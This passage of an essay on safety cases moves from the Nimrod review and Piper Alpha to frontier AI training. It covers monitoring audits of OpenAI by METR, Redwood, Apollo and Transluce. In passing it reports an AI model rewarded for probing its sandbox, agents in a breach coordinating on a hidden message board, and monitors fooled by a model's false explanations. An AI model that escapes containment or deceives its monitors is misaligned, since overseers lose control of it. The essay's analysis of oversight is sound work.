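Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", make them short and readable, and have the people who operated the equipment help to write them. He warned that writers who start from the conclusion that an aircraft is safe tend to collect support for it instead of analysing the risks. Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 accidents, made a similar criticism in a 2011 paper on safety cases. She thought engineers should set out to show that a system is unsafe, since people usually find what they are looking for. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who design methods for safety arguments, have since proposed that writers record every doubt about the argument they can think of (a "defeater"), along with the evidence that answers it.

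Independent review was another remedy. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) describes the government's plans for a military aviation authority, changes to how the armed forces managed airworthiness, and a different relationship with industry. The authority began work in 2010 and was separate from the teams that bought and maintained aircraft.

Haddon-Cave also criticised ten people by name. SKYbrary's *Nimrod Review* quotes him as saying he did so only where he thought it "necessary, fair, proportionate and in the public interest". Under the rules that followed, named officers called duty holders are personally responsible for the safety of the aircraft they operate. This gives them a reason to read the file before signing it, though fear of blame can also make people slower to report problems.

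The last remedy is to reopen the case when conditions change. In November 2004, a hot-air duct failed on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have alerted people to the danger from hot air near fuel, but the safety case work carried on without a proper reassessment. A useful safety case would list in advance the events that require reopening it, such as the failure of a part assumed to be reliable.

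### Do safety cases make anything safer?

There is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Leveson complained in 2011 that hardly anyone had carefully evaluated the method, although governments were making it compulsory. The usual example of their success is North Sea oil. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required a safety case for every offshore installation, and it has had no comparable offshore disaster since. But operators changed their equipment and working procedures in the same years, and a new regulator took over, so nobody can tell from the record how much the safety cases contributed. In 2006, William Greenwell and colleagues examined real safety arguments and catalogued common errors of reasoning in them.

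Defenders of safety cases reply that the Nimrod shows what happens when people don't follow the method, no version of which permits a reviewer to approve reports unread. They add that a checklist of fixed rules can miss a new hazard, while a safety case requires the operator to explain why its own system is safe.

That reply is fair, but regulators have to judge a method by how organisations use it under time and budget pressure. The best argument for safety cases may be the more modest one that they put assumptions in writing, where somebody can test them. After the incident of 20 September 2026, OpenAI could tell from its safety case exactly which assumption had failed. It could have learned this beforehand if someone had tried to break that assumption.

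Researchers could test at least part of the method by giving reviewers real safety cases, some altered to omit a serious hazard or include false evidence, and counting how many reviewers notice.

### Safety cases for training AI models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that companies building the most advanced models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and that a safety case is one way to do this. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring developers to make a safety case before continuing a frontier training run.

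The word "continues" matters because training changes the system the case describes. A safety case written on the first day of training covers a model that has not yet learned most of what it will be able to do. A model that earns rewards for probing its surroundings, as OpenAI's research model did, may become harder to contain while its sandbox stays the same. A developer would need to update the case at set points in training and whenever the model's behavior contradicted it.

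The incidents of 2026 suggest what such a case would have to show.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot reach outside systems | Probes through every machine and shared service, and attacks by capable agents | A service with an outside connection that nobody tested |
| The monitor will notice if it does | Detection and false alarm rates on planted violations that its designers had not seen | Kinds of violation missing from the test, or a model whose false explanations the monitor believes |
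| Someone will stop the run in time | Timed rehearsals that staff did not expect | An automatic stop that fails, or confusion about who decides |
| All of this is still true today | A named person's approval after each significant change | A model more capable than the one in the tests |

The second claim is the hardest to support as long as developers publish no detection rates. The first is also difficult, because a list of repaired flaws cannot prove that none remain. A developer could still make an honest case for continuing a run if it stated that doubt and showed that the second and third claims would hold even if the first failed.

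OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports state which claim the test was meant to support. This would help prevent a result from being used to support a different claim. For example, a model's failure to hack a practice network is some evidence of its skill level, but a safety case should not cite it as evidence that the model's sandbox is closed.

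### The review of OpenAI's monitoring

A developer that writes its own safety case has a strong interest in its conclusion. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access".

Outsiders had already tried such an arrangement at OpenAI. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms, which the two groups published on 22 October with a summary of their findings. The researchers could see internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers on site, where they worked on company devices that never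 left the premises.

METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. Their findings describe the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it.

The result still supports outside review, because two people found problems in three weeks that OpenAI's own staff had missed or not yet fixed. It is much weaker evidence of how good the monitoring is now, because the public summary gives no detection rate and a reader cannot tell whether the repairs worked.

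OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary. METR and Redwood had agreed to this and given OpenAI the right to remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier reviews, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI removed. There is good reason to keep the details of a monitoring flaw private, since an attacker or a model might use them. But that reason does not apply to facts such as how many serious flaws the reviewers found or how many OpenAI had repaired.

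METR had done its earlier work under other conditions. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed AI agents used inside four companies, said that the companies had removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

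### What the embedded evaluators may see

On 22 September, OpenAI set out four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the principles would give a developer time to fix problems before the assessors publish them. On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

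| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a second review of its monitors still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

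These are useful questions, but the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the participating Transluce staff and decides whether to grant their requests for further access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly withdrawing.

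OpenAI answered that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of work and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can also ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list.

The Hugging Face case shows why conversations with staff matter. An assessor who saw only the files that the leaders of the July response thought relevant could have missed the agents' message board, as those leaders did. According to Apollo Research's announcement, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also cannot publish information from an employee discussion unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

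Time is also short. Apollo has a team of six for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce has six weeks. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI, notes that the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had only six days on site. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR estimates in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* that a full investigation of a serious incident could take weeks or months. It would want investigators to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data for earlier cases.

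The rules on publication vary considerably between reviews.

| Review | What the developer can hold back | What the reviewers can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies, February to March 2026 | Sensitive information | Whether missing material affected the conclusions |
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June | OpenAI had to approve the post | That OpenAI had to approve it |
| METR and Redwood, monitoring, July to August | Everything beyond a broad summary, and sensitive parts of that | That OpenAI could remove material, but not independently what it removed |
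| Apollo Research, from November | Confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable | How the omissions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce, from December | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions affected its conclusions |

The rule on internal-only models leaves a serious gap. The Hugging Face breach involved one such model, and if Transluce found a similar problem in another, it could not publish the result. It could give the full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which would help only if the committee acted on them.

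As thezvi noted, none of the four assessments is mainly meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's comes closest to the Nimrod problem, because it may involve reading safety case documents. The Nimrod's independent adviser could have read the reports but didn't. OpenAI's assessors seem keen to read everything, but they depend on the company to show them the right material.

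Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Its main audience is OpenAI's staff, and thezvi likened the arrangement to contract work. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it should not count as a fourth outside assessment. Transluce, by contrast, is taking no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace.

### Laws that require audits

OpenAI agreed to these assessments voluntarily and linked them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is also voluntary. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI accepted independent assessments of its safety controls in the accord. A company can narrow or end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient.

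Existing law relies heavily on disclosure. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The European code, which is voluntary, also calls for outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions. Illinois's SB 315 is stricter and requires audits.

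Court cases may reveal more. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". OpenAI may have to produce internal records that no assessor could have published, though lawsuits usually come after the harm.

Requiring an audit does not ensure that the audit is thorough. The Ministry of Defence's rules already called for independent scrutiny of the Nimrod safety case, and QinetiQ's endorsement appeared to satisfy them. A law could help prevent this by requiring auditors to list the documents they read, the tests they repeated and the requests that the developer refused. It could also give them the right to return and check the repairs, which METR and Redwood had not done when they published their summary in October.
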